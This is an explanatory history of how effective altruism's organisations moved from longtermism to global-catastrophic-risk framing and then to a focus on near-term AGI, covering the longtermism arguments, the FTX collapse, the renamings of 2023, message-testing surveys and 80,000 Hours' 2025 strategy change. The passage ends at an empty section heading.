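# How effective altruism's institutions moved from longtermism to AGI urgency, 2020–2025

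## Longtermism's public rise and the collapse of FTX, 2020–2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It began in Oxford around 2009 and first focused on global poverty. By 2022 its best-known advocates were also arguing for longtermism, the view that the fate of people who will live thousands or millions of years from now should weigh heavily in what people do today. Longtermism was then the usual public reason within EA for working on the dangers of artificial intelligence. By 2025 several of the movement's main organisations were instead justifying this work by saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, might be only a few years away.

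The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to persuade people to pledge a substantial part of their income to effective charities. In 2011 MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and online forum, chose its name by vote at the end of that year. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and was for years the largest funder of EA projects. The FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, rivalled it for less than nine months in 2022.

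### The argument for longtermism

MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. He first defined it as the view that the value of our actions depends above all on their effects in the very long run. He later called that claim "strong longtermism" and used "longtermism" for a milder view. He wanted "longtermist" to work like "environmentalist", which describes someone who thinks protecting the environment is important, but not that it is the only important thing. In 2022, he told newspaper readers that longtermists consider making the long-term future go better "a key moral priority of our time".

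*The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2019 working paper by Greaves and MacAskill, gave the strong version a full defence. They imagine a philanthropist, Shivani, who wants to spend $10,000 in whatever way would most improve the world. They assume that a person's welfare counts the same whenever that person lives, and their argument depends heavily on this assumption. If Shivani discounted future welfare by just 1 percent a year, everything after the first century would account for little more than a third of the total value, even if the population stayed steady for ever.

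Suppose civilisation has a 1 percent chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, with 10 billion people living in each century. The expected number of future people is then a quadrillion (10^15), or roughly 100,000 for everyone alive today.

Now take two things Shivani might do with her money. Let ΔS be the average yearly difference in value between them over the next t years, and ΔL the average yearly difference from then until some final date T. The whole difference is

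tΔS + (T − t)ΔL

If t is 100 years, a 1 percent chance that the second period lasts a billion years gives it an expected length of about 10 million years, which is 100,000 times the length of the first. The long-run term is therefore larger than the short-run term unless ΔL is less than a hundred-thousandth of ΔS.

The doubtful step is the claim that ΔL can be even that large, since the effects of most good deeds fade. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some states of the world persist once they begin. Extinction is the clearest case, and making it slightly less likely this century changes the prospects of every later century.

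They estimated the costs of this in a 2021 revision, and Thornley's *Summary* gives the main figures. Spending $250 billion on stronger healthcare systems might lower the risk of extinction over the next hundred years by about 1 in 2.2 million. With 10^24 expected future people, that is about 200 million extra lives per $100. The best "near-termist" giving, the movement's label for work judged by its effect on people or animals alive now or soon, saves about 0.025 lives per $100.

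The gap depends heavily on the 10^24 figure, which allows for a chance that humanity will settle space or create digital minds. The same revision also gives a much lower figure, 100 trillion people, for a humanity that stays on Earth. On that figure, the healthcare spending yields about 0.018 lives per $100, slightly worse than the best near-termist charities. The huge margin therefore comes from modest chances of enormous populations. Greaves and MacAskill treat a related worry, which philosophers call fanaticism, as one of the most pressing objections to their view. The objection is that it seems wrong to spend $1 billion on a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe when the same money would almost certainly help many people now. They reply that a flat refusal to act on small chances also has implausible consequences, and that the chances here may not be so small. They hold this conclusion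 only tentatively.

Vaden Masrani was among the early critics who thought the whole approach wrong. In *Against longtermism* (2020), a reply to the first version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, he took strong longtermism to mean ignoring whatever happens in the next 100 to 1,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill had written something close to that, but only as a first step, after which near-term effects act as tie-breakers. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney have since concluded that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they leave open whether a more expansive one is true.

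### How AI risk followed

The argument so far could equally have produced a movement devoted to pandemics and asteroids. One reason AI became the leading priority comes from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with who comes to exist. Many people think it is good to make lives happy but see no great loss if happy people are never born. On that view, preventing extinction loses much of its long-term value. Steering the development of a superintelligent AI would still matter a great deal, because such a system could shape how people live for a very long time, and a future full of miserable lives is bad on any plausible moral view.

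In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. His estimate for AI that escapes human control was 1 in 10, more than half of the total.

Ord explained his one in ten estimate for AI in episode #72 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He gave even odds that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a one in five chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. Neither number has a track record behind it, so the estimate is a considered guess, and Ord has presented it as one. He had better evidence for natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has survived for some 2,000 centuries, and if the risk had been 1 percent per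 century, the odds of surviving that long would be about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be far lower. In *The Precipice Revisited*, in February 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT came out, Ord reported that none of his estimates had moved very far and that the picture for AI was mixed.

Nothing in this required AGI to be close. People in the field use the word "timelines" for a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, and Ord's timeline was a coin toss over a hundred years. With the whole future at stake, that was enough. (A one in ten chance of disaster this century would also alarm people who give the far future no thought, and advocates later leaned on that.)

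An existential catastrophe, in the technical sense used here, is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The EA Forum Wiki's *Existential catastrophe* lists Ord's three kinds as extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a dystopia without escape. "Global catastrophe" is a broader term that also includes a worldwide collapse from which people eventually recover. The difference is vast to a longtermist, because recovery preserves the prospect of quadrillions of future lives, but it matters much less to someone thinking about the people who would die in the collapse. The US Congress drew the line elsewhere in its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. In that setting, according to a RAND Corporation report by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), existential risk means human extinction alone, while global catastrophic risk covers incidents that could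 significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide.

### *What We Owe the Future*

MacAskill presented the case to a general audience in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022. The book defends the milder claim with the same argument in plain words: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives better. AI is one of several concerns in the book, along with engineered pandemics, great-power war and economic stagnation, and appears mainly as a technology that could permanently fix one set of values in place. MacAskill asks readers to give to effective organisations, consider these problems when choosing a career, and take part in politics.

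MacAskill wrote an essay for *The New York Times* to accompany the book's launch. He asked readers to imagine living the life of every person still to come, and then to consider how much carbon dioxide they would want people today to emit and how careful they would want them to be with technologies that could derail the future. *The New Yorker* published a long profile of him the same month, *Time* put effective altruism on its cover, and Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter as a close match for his own philosophy.

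Reviewers who examined the arguments closely had more reservations. In the *Boston Review*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya questioned the book's population ethics. MacAskill rejects the common intuition that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, which Setiya thought more defensible than the book allows. If the intuition is right, extinction is still terrible for those who die, but the absence of trillions of future people does not make it worse. Other critics regretted the loss of the movement's old standards of proof. A later essay in *Quillette* contrasted GiveWell, a charity evaluator with 37 full-time researchers checking whether aid programmes work, with grants for AI safety, where there are few measures of success and grantmakers are hard to hold to account.

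### The Future Fund

By the time the book appeared, longtermism also had a great deal of new money. The Future Fund had opened at the end of February 2022, planning to distribute at least $100 million that year, and its staff thought they could distribute as much as $1 billion. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, the founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. At 20 he had decided to "earn to give", the EA term for making as much money as possible in order to donate it. MacAskill was on the Fund's founding team of four, and Nick Beckstead ran it. Greaves and MacAskill cite Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis as a forerunner of their own argument. According to a community newsletter, *EA Updates for April 2022*, the plan would put the Fund on a similar level to Open Philanthropy.

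The Future Fund spent quickly. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and that roughly another $25 million was likely to follow soon. Nearly half of the grants were for less than $50,000. The fund had given more than 100 outsiders budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. It also funded 69 of the more than 1,700 applications to an open call. Longview Philanthropy, which makes longtermist grants itself, received $15 million, and $150,000 went towards a memoir by Moncef Slaoui, who had directed the American covid vaccine programme.

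In mid-2022, the newest longtermist fund was putting most of its money into areas other than AI. AI received the most grants, 76, but they came to about $20 million, or 15 percent of the total. Effective altruism itself got $34 million, and work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophe got $30 million.

### The collapse and its effect on longtermism

In early November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the exchange could not pay them. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on Thursday 10 November, and *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported the resignations the next morning. In an open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and their colleagues raised the possibility of "deception or dishonesty" in the business that had funded their work. They wrote that they were "unable to perform our work or process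 grants" (Gizmodo, 2022) and were devastated that the Fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy on Friday 11 November. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants while it assessed the effects of the loss.

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. The damage to the movement's reputation has lasted. In August 2026, *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) still described the movement as recovering from FTX.

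The collapse was bound to hurt effective altruism, since Bankman-Fried was its most famous donor and the model case of earning to give. Longtermism suffered too, partly because of its ties to his money. The Fund existed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and MacAskill, longtermism's public face, had worked for it while promoting his book. Many people also saw a link between the crime and longtermist reasoning. If trillions of lives are at stake, almost anything might seem worth doing for their sake, and one complaint in the Quillette essay is that longtermist ambitions "ostensibly justify any cost in the present". Bankman-Fried's own remarks fed this suspicion. In a podcast interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a hypothetical bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 percent chance of losing it, and he was willing to play, with some caveats.

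Longtermism does not imply that fraud is justified, however, and the published argument for it rules fraud out. Greaves and MacAskill's case for a duty to help the far future covers only actions that have much better effects than the alternatives, require little personal sacrifice and, in Thornley's summary, "do not violate any serious moral constraints". Donating to pandemic prevention meets these conditions, but taking customers' deposits does not. A trader could also use the same reasoning to justify stealing to buy malaria nets, so the temptation is not unique to longtermists.

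This reply is less convincing to anyone who thinks that only consequences matter. They would reject the clause about constraints, and in their view larger stakes do excuse worse conduct. They could still decide against fraud because it is likely to be discovered and badly damage the cause it was meant to fund, as this one did.

The reply also leaves out a complaint about Bankman-Fried's past conduct, which had little to do with philosophy. In the week of the collapse, Kerry Vaughan, who had friends at Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, posted a Twitter thread that readers took as accusing the movement of laundering his reputation. Vaughan then clarified, under the letter from Beckstead and colleagues on the EA Forum, that the complaint was about how Bankman-Fried had behaved at Alameda years earlier and whether people in the movement should have been warier of him. Vaughan was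 not claiming that EA's leaders or the Fund's staff had known of any fraud.

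## From longtermism to global catastrophic risk, 2022–2024

Months before FTX collapsed, some people inside effective altruism were arguing that the movement should stop leading with longtermism. They agreed that AI and engineered pandemics deserved a great deal of work, but objected to asking newcomers to accept a contested moral philosophy first, when these dangers might kill people who are alive now. By late 2023, in keeping with this argument, several funds and grantmaking teams had adopted the label "global catastrophic risk" (GCR) in their names.

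### The case for leaving out the far future

In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, Neel Nanda (2022) reduced the case for working on existential risk ("x-risk") to two claims, which leaves listeners fewer premises to reject. The claims are that AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1 percent chance. Nanda thought either claim could justify spending a career on the problem under most reasonable moral views.

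Nanda worked full-time on AI safety, had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, and put the chance of extinction from AI at perhaps 10 to 20 percent. But Nanda did not really identify as a longtermist, cared more about people alive today than about distant generations, and doubted total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, including by creating happy people. These views made little difference to which work Nanda thought was worth doing.

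Nanda admitted that people who learn only the conclusion may never learn the habit that led to it, which was comparing causes. If the early movement had recruited this way, it might have become a campaign against global poverty and never considered other causes.

The blogger Scott Alexander was blunter that April, in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. A well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. Transformative AI here means AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI might therefore arrive within the lifetime of anyone under about 50, and kill them and everyone they know. Alexander thought it perverse to start with the moral standing of people in the year 30,000.

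Alexander also looked for cases where a longtermist and a thoughtful "short-termist" would disagree, and found few. A longtermist might pay for a tiny permanent rise in economic growth, or for slow improvements in a society's values. The two might also disagree over whether to lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, these options are equal for someone who counts only the living, but a longtermist would strongly prefer trying to prevent the war. Alexander conceded that the example was rigged, because nobody can buy certain relief for a billion people.

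### Counting only people alive now

As an illustration, suppose a programme cuts the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. There are about 8 billion people alive, so the expected number of lives saved is

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000

If a top charity saves a life for $5,000, saving that many lives through it would cost $4 billion, so the programme is a better buy if it costs less. Alexander made a similar calculation for a one-in-a-million chance, which came to 7,000 lives, or about $30 million if saved through charities like those GiveWell recommends. He doubted that anyone was really asking for $30 million for a one-in-a-million chance, since nobody can calculate such small probabilities reliably and the money should achieve much more.

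The result depends mostly on the 1 in 10,000, which is an assumption. The population is not in dispute, and the estimated cost of saving a life is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but the estimated effect of the programme could be. To match the charity, each $1 billion has to reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 40,000. On a smaller scale, Giving What We Can's *Cause areas* tells donors that $5,000 would pay for about a week of research into a problem such as AI alignment or biosecurity, and that the research might achieve nothing. To be worth one life saved, that week must lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 8 billion, an effect too small for anyone to measure.

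By the same arithmetic, longtermism is still needed to justify expensive ways of removing small risks, though not cheap ways of removing large ones. Greaves and MacAskill's $250 billion healthcare programme would save about 3,600 people alive now from extinction, at $69 million each, leaving aside its other health benefits. Malaria nets save lives thousands of times more cheaply.

The present-lives case also depends on the danger coming fairly soon, because a catastrophe in 2110 would kill few people who are alive today. Ord's argument worked with even odds of AGI over a whole century, while Alexander's and Nanda's gets stronger as timelines shorten.

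The argument is also still one for altruists. The programme in the example reduces any one person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which would hardly justify a change of career. The large number comes from adding up the benefits to everyone else.

MacAskill answered Alexander in a long comment under the post, around the time *What We Owe the Future* came out. He thought the agreement between longtermists and everyone else was fragile, and he wanted advocates to promote their goals because the best means to a goal can change. For instance, people who give up meat for their health may replace beef with chicken.

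He gave three ways the x-risk pitch could go wrong. It could distract from futures in which humanity survives but AI locks in bad values, where he thought much of the potential value was at stake. It could also create enthusiasts for faster AI, because someone who cares only about the present generation might accept some risk of disaster for a chance at an extremely long and happy life. And if AI progress slowed over the next ten years, people who had joined out of fear would drift away. That slowdown has not happened, but the worry about enthusiasts is harder to dismiss, because the focus on the present generation that makes the pitch simple could also lead people to favor faster AI.

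### Zabel's memo

Claire Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that paid for much longtermist recruitment, so Zabel's view of how to recruit mattered. Zabel drafted a memo for a retreat in July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed, and published it with light edits on 2 June 2023 as *EA and Longtermism: not a crux for saving the world*. A crux is a belief that would change what you do if you gave it up. The memo presented Zabel's personal hypothesis, not Open Philanthropy's official position.

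Many of Zabel's colleagues had come to existential risk through effective altruism and then longtermism. By 2022 most of them were mainly worried about technology that might arrive soon. Zabel asked them to imagine waking up with no memory of this history and hearing the arguments about imminent risk for the first time. They would probably try to persuade people that the risks were large and close, rather than invent two demanding philosophies and teach those first.

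Zabel suspected that the old route was losing good people who found it too philosophical or too utilitarian. The word "longtermism" also suggests sustainability and distant problems, which is misleading if the danger is near. It also felt "a bit dicey", as a matter of honesty, to introduce people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up focused on one particular cause. Some staff in global health and animal welfare felt that the x-risk people were damaging their reputations and crowding them out. The same community also had to accommodate researchers who wanted to talk freely about insect sentience and government policy staff who needed to look respectable.

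The old approach had made more sense ten years earlier, when the risks seemed more remote. Since then AI had improved, more credible people had made the case for concern, and respected institutions had handled covid worse than many expected. In a note added for publication, Zabel wrote that progress in AI now seemed a stronger consideration than all the others.

Zabel thought the strongest counterargument was that a surprisingly large share of the people doing useful work on existential risk had come through effective altruism. Zabel knew of relatively few whom the x-risk message alone had drawn in, though this was less true by 2023. "Existential risk" is also not an especially natural category, and it might be better to recruit directly into AI safety or biosecurity. Some of Zabel's readers particularly wanted people with broad altruistic values around powerful technology. Effective altruism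 had also given x-risk a friendlier image, but Zabel thought that advantage had shrunk a lot "over the last year" and might have disappeared. If that line dates from 2023, FTX is the obvious explanation.

Zabel ended with a list of "anti-claims", conclusions readers might wrongly draw from the memo. She thought effective altruism should keep recruiting under its own name, and that a "medium-sized reallocation" away from that for a few years would be enough. She still considered "longtermism" a useful word for what it describes. She also thought work on existential risk could diverge from the movement's wider goals. For example, the wellbeing of digital minds might one day seem more important than preventing AI from escaping human control, and the two aims could conflict.

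### The new names

The GCR label was in use before the FTX scandal. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, announced a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund on 26 October 2022, about two weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy. It told donors that some of the work passes a simple cost-benefit test without any commitment to longtermism, but also that it considered the long-term future among the most important things to work on.

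Most of the renaming followed in 2023. By November, Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy had changed its name from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The team described its aim as building the community of people who work on threats to humanity. It did not drop effective altruism, and two of its members, Rose and Bergal, invited applications in *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism*.

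The Longtermism Fund, which Longview Philanthropy ran, became the Emerging Challenges Fund, and donors heard about the change on 28 November 2023. Giving What We Can had started the fund in August 2022 and written its public reports. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, explained that Giving What We Can had stepped back to evaluate the fund more impartially, and that grantmaking would not materially change. That explains the transfer, but not why the new name dropped "longtermism". Giving What We Can continued to describe the fund's purpose as safeguarding "the long-term future of humanity". The fund stopped taking new donations in 2026, after granting more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors, because Longview wanted to concentrate on advising major donors (Longview Philanthropy, *Emerging Challenges Fund*).

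Giving What We Can also changed the title of its cause area page from "Safeguarding the long-term future" to *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, "to better reflect the causes and organisations we now recommend". It had also called the area "creating a better future". The new name appeared on the recommendations it published on 27 November 2023. The change may not be permanent, because a menu on its website advertising its picks for 2026 lists both "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Existential Risk", the latter with the tagline "Protect future generations".

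### Barnes's objections

On the same day as those recommendations, Tom Barnes posted a list of objections on the EA Forum titled "Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift" (Barnes 2023, *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*). He guessed that public relations explained almost all of the shift. He accepted that the shift would probably bring more money and people to the work, but thought it had drawbacks.

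First, the new label, "global catastrophic risk," hides a distinction that is very important to longtermists, between catastrophes humanity recovers from and those it does not. A pandemic that killed 99 percent of people would be almost as bad as extinction if we count only present lives, but it would leave 80 million survivors who might rebuild.

The label also leaves out longtermist work unrelated to catastrophes, such as reforming institutions or investing money for future philanthropists to spend. Barnes illustrated this complaint with an example in which preventing extinction might secure a mediocre future with 1 percent of the value humanity could achieve. Turning that future into an excellent one would then be worth 99 times as much as preventing extinction.

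Barnes also doubted that GCR work was the best way to help people and animals alive today, and guessed that reducing the suffering of farmed animals would do more. If GCR work were the best way to help even those alive today, people in the movement would seem to have little reason to keep donating to global health.

The remaining complaint was about candour. Barnes found it "somewhat deceptive" to recruit people for one reason while privately holding another. The community had promoted longtermism heavily when MacAskill's book came out, then nearly disowned the word a year later with little acknowledgement of the change.

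Zabel replied in the same thread that "this isn't mostly a PR thing for me" and pointed out that the memo dated from the summer of 2022. According to Zabel, people doing outreach had actually been trying to interest others in AI risk and had used less accurate words out of habit. Zabel added that shorter AI timelines had since substantially strengthened the preference for "GCR" over "longtermism". The early draft is good evidence that Zabel did not form the view in response to FTX's collapse. It does less to explain why other organisations were ready to act on that view in 2023.

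Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, found longtermism compelling and was disappointed by the move away from it. But Townsend denied that the organisation had chosen its new label, "global catastrophic risks", for the sake of its image. Giving What We Can meant the label to cover both donors who want to protect future generations and donors who think the danger in the next few decades is reason enough to give. It would still recommend a charity that made sense only to the first group. Townsend named Zabel's memo among the arguments that had persuaded the team.

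A technical AI safety researcher posting as Vanessa, who was not a longtermist, objected to the phrase "PR concerns" because it implied that everyone doing the work secretly was one. On this view, the label describes a real coalition, which could include people who care mainly about their own country or family, since a catastrophe that kills most people would kill most of them too.

Barnes asked Vanessa whether an impartial donor with no belief in longtermism should choose AI and other catastrophic risks over animals and global health, and Vanessa said yes. Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project reported that the group's rough estimates favoured GCR work even over a ten-year horizon, for donors who can tolerate very uncertain figures, though the group had not yet compared this work with animal welfare. Ryan Greenblatt also thought GCR work would probably be the better choice,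 because people now alive might enjoy vastly better lives if advanced AI goes well. Greenblatt conceded that someone who cares only about experiences much like today's might do better by speeding up AI, which is close to what MacAskill had feared.

A commenter called Arepo questioned whether there had been any shift, because the charities around the Centre for Effective Altruism still seemed to favour longtermist projects, and the movement's global health fund had closed while its Long-Term Future Fund carried on. The renamings are consistent with a weaker version of this doubt, since Townsend promised donors in a report that the name would change but the grants would stay roughly the same. Barnes's complaint, however, was mostly about the names.

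Arepo would have welcomed a real shift and thought the earlier pitch was the dishonest one. Arepo argued that telling people a catastrophe could kill everyone they know is misleading if you would pay little attention to a catastrophe that spared a tiny fraction of humanity. This is a fair criticism of some longtermists, but not of Nanda, who had written that civilisational collapse seemed terrible whether or not it led to extinction.

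### What the public and the movement think

Nobody in this argument had good evidence about which terms worked best. MacAskill had cited earlier message tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders and charities, in which "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". But David Moss of Rethink Priorities told Barnes in November 2023 that those studies were not designed to answer this question and that he knew of no direct test. Rethink Priorities sought funding for one in *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, and Open Philanthropy later contributed.

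The results came out in November 2024. Rethink Priorities showed about 2,100 American adults a set of names, a set of descriptions, or both together. Longtermism did badly in all three conditions, and more people picked it as their least favourite than picked anything else. Global catastrophic risk reduction did fairly well throughout. In a second study, about 1,200 British adults rated names with descriptions on a seven-point scale:

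| Idea | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 |
| Effective giving | 5.65 |
| Longtermism | 4.75 |

The researchers estimated that about 78 percent of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. Longtermism still scored above the midpoint of 4, so the typical respondent mildly liked it. The descriptions also differed in appeal. The one for catastrophic risk listed pandemics and nuclear war, while the one for longtermism was abstract and mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away".

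Another study, of about 1,400 Americans, is relevant to the "you might die" pitch. It compared milder and more controversial descriptions of the same causes, and people generally preferred the milder ones. For AI, the milder description was about making it safe through research and regulation, while the more controversial one mentioned human extinction. Rethink Priorities called all three studies pilots and warned against relying on them too heavily. They measured how much people liked a phrase, not whether it would lead them to donate or change careers.

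Members of the movement had always been more divided over longtermism than its public image suggested. The main 2022 survey, which Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey*, drew about 3,000 responses in November and December, as FTX was collapsing. About 46 percent of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37 percent disagreed. Yet about 64 percent gave their highest rating to at least one cause the survey classed as longtermist, such as AI risk or biosecurity. So, like Nanda, at least one in six apparently gave such a cause their highest rating without endorsing longtermism. Longtermist beliefs were still correlated with giving AI risk a higher priority, but much less with support for biosecurity or nuclear security.

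A smaller survey a year later, with about 600 respondents, asked how the movement should divide its resources. On average, respondents said it should give 30 percent to global health and development, 23 percent to AI risk, 19 percent to farmed animals and 16 percent to other existential risks.

By the 2024 survey, which had around 1,850 responses, AI risk had caught up with global health and poverty at the top of the list of causes. Members' agreement with the longtermist statement had fallen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale since 2022, a much smaller change than the one in the organisations' vocabulary.

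## 80,000 Hours' decision to focus on AGI, 2025–2026

The renamings of 2023 mostly left the underlying work unchanged, but in March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would now put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI (80,000 Hours, 2025). In April it published a lightly edited version of the post, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, on its own website.

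80,000 Hours gave three reasons for focusing on AGI. AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms that would apply to AGI, so people could still influence them. And 80,000 Hours could help more people do so while there was time.

80,000 Hours' argument for focusing on AGI rested mostly on timing. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 but kept covering other problems. By 2025 it thought it should no longer divide its attention. It had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and it wanted to do that before covering other problems.

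### The evidence for AGI by 2030

Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, wrote the companion article, *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025). He attributed recent progress to companies training larger base models, teaching them to reason through problems in steps, letting them think for longer before answering, and building software that lets them carry out tasks with many steps.

The year 2030 matters because spending on computing power and research cannot keep growing at its current rate much beyond then. By that time, either AI will be good enough to sustain or speed up its own development, or progress will start to slow. On this view, the chance of AGI is unusually high in the next few years, and if it has not arrived by the early 2030s, it will probably take longer.

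Todd described the process in more detail in a May 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If an AI company's revenue grows fivefold, it can spend five times as much on chips. Because the next generation of chips is about twice as efficient, the company gets roughly ten times the computing power. Recently, ten times the computing power had brought in about ten times the revenue, which pays for the next round. This link between computing power and revenue is the least secure step, because customers may not keep paying in proportion. Todd accepted that chips would become harder to supply and that this could slow progress considerably.

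According to 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*, by the end of 2024 the leading models matched human experts on tests of realistic coding and AI research engineering tasks that take people less than two hours, and beat people with PhDs on difficult science questions. But few jobs consist of two-hour tasks with clear answers, so these results were better evidence of how fast AI was progressing than of how close AGI was.

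The heads of the AI companies had become more confident too. In autumn 2024 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI could arrive in as little as a decade, and by January 2025 his estimate was three to five years. Company heads have an obvious interest in making such predictions, and Todd thought they were too optimistic. He said in the audio version of the article that AGI by 2030 was definitely not guaranteed. That June, 80,000 Hours sent its newsletter subscribers a piece on why AGI might take longer, possibly decades.

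### What changed in the work

The decision affected written articles most. 80,000 Hours expected to publish nothing new on topics unrelated to AGI "for the foreseeable future", and it almost entirely stopped investigating careers in other causes. Its older articles stayed online, but it might promote them less. Staff were to judge each project by how much it would help AI go better rather than by how closely it was related to AI. Work on engineered pandemics could therefore still qualify, as could the new edition of the general career guide, which was nearly finished and already had a publisher.

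80,000 Hours (2025) listed the first results in its review of 2023 to mid-2025. The web team had published profiles of AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse of AI, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their roles. The podcast team, which had covered a wide range of subjects, was hiring to release far more on AI and considering three episodes a week. By autumn 2026, the podcast's guests were discussing how to verify a US–China deal on AI and whether AIs should have legal rights. In the monologue *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin recommended putting pressure on the leading AI companies as an underrated career.

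The advising team had less to change, because it already gave priority to people interested in AI risk. It raised its bar for applicants, which cut the number of calls by about 20 percent, and began approaching people who could soon contribute to AI safety. The job board still lists jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, since adding them takes little time away from finding AI jobs. But the bar for these jobs is now higher, and the board relies more on outside evaluators, so it may miss jobs at less established organisations.

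Concern about AI timelines had affected one programme well before the announcement. In 2023, 80,000 Hours restarted its headhunting service, which sends employers lists of candidates, partly because transformative AI seemed more likely to come soon, which made a service with quick results more attractive.

The early figures were good. A 34-minute video about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review. People had already spent more than twice as many hours on 80,000 Hours' content in 2025 as in all of 2024, mostly because of video. After automating much of its work, the headhunting team completed 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, up from a previous record of 47. It also knew of 15 cases that year of someone taking a job that probably would have gone unfilled.

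Those 15 hires are better evidence of success than the millions of views, but they are few, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it is hard to know what would have happened without it. It also warned that the review was rosier than a longer one would have been. Its *Half-year update* for the end of 2025 reported more mixed results from a later survey of employers. The job board had supplied about a fifth of the top candidates at the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, and satisfaction was steady at 8 out of 10, but the number of weaker applicants had risen. None of these figures measure whether the change of strategy has made AI safer.

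### Urgency or ethics?

80,000 Hours denied that its values had changed. It said in the forum version of the announcement that "EA values" were still important, and on its website it answered the question of whether the shift represented a change in values with "No — not at all". In both versions, it said it aimed to do the most good for others "over the long term".

Its later publications support this. In its May 2026 strategy statement, 80,000 Hours (2026) said that improving the prospects of all future generations is one of the most morally important things people can do, and linked to an explanation of longtermism. The staff values it published that autumn begin with increasing wellbeing over the long term. Arden Koehler, who runs the website, agreed in a forum poll that effects on the far future matter most in deciding what we ought to do. Jess Binksmith, the chief of staff, told a commenter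 that the organisation's definition of impact still included animals and that it had no plans to change this.

The claim seems right as far as 80,000 Hours' own reasoning goes. It already thought AI was the most important problem when it expected a longer wait, and a nearer date gave it a stronger reason not to spend time on anything else. But the change is less neutral than it may sound, because shorter timelines are a reason to hurry and don't determine which problem to work on. 80,000 Hours had chosen AI years earlier, partly on longtermist assumptions that many of its readers do not share. Those readers need some other reason to put AI first, such as the argument Nanda and Alexander made in 2022, which was based on the lives of people alive today.

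The collapse of FTX seems to have delayed this decision more than caused it. 80,000 Hours' chief executive left to run its parent charity during the crisis, and the organisation had interim leaders until Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024. In its review, the organisation said ambitious long-term plans were hard to make during that period.

### Objections to the shift

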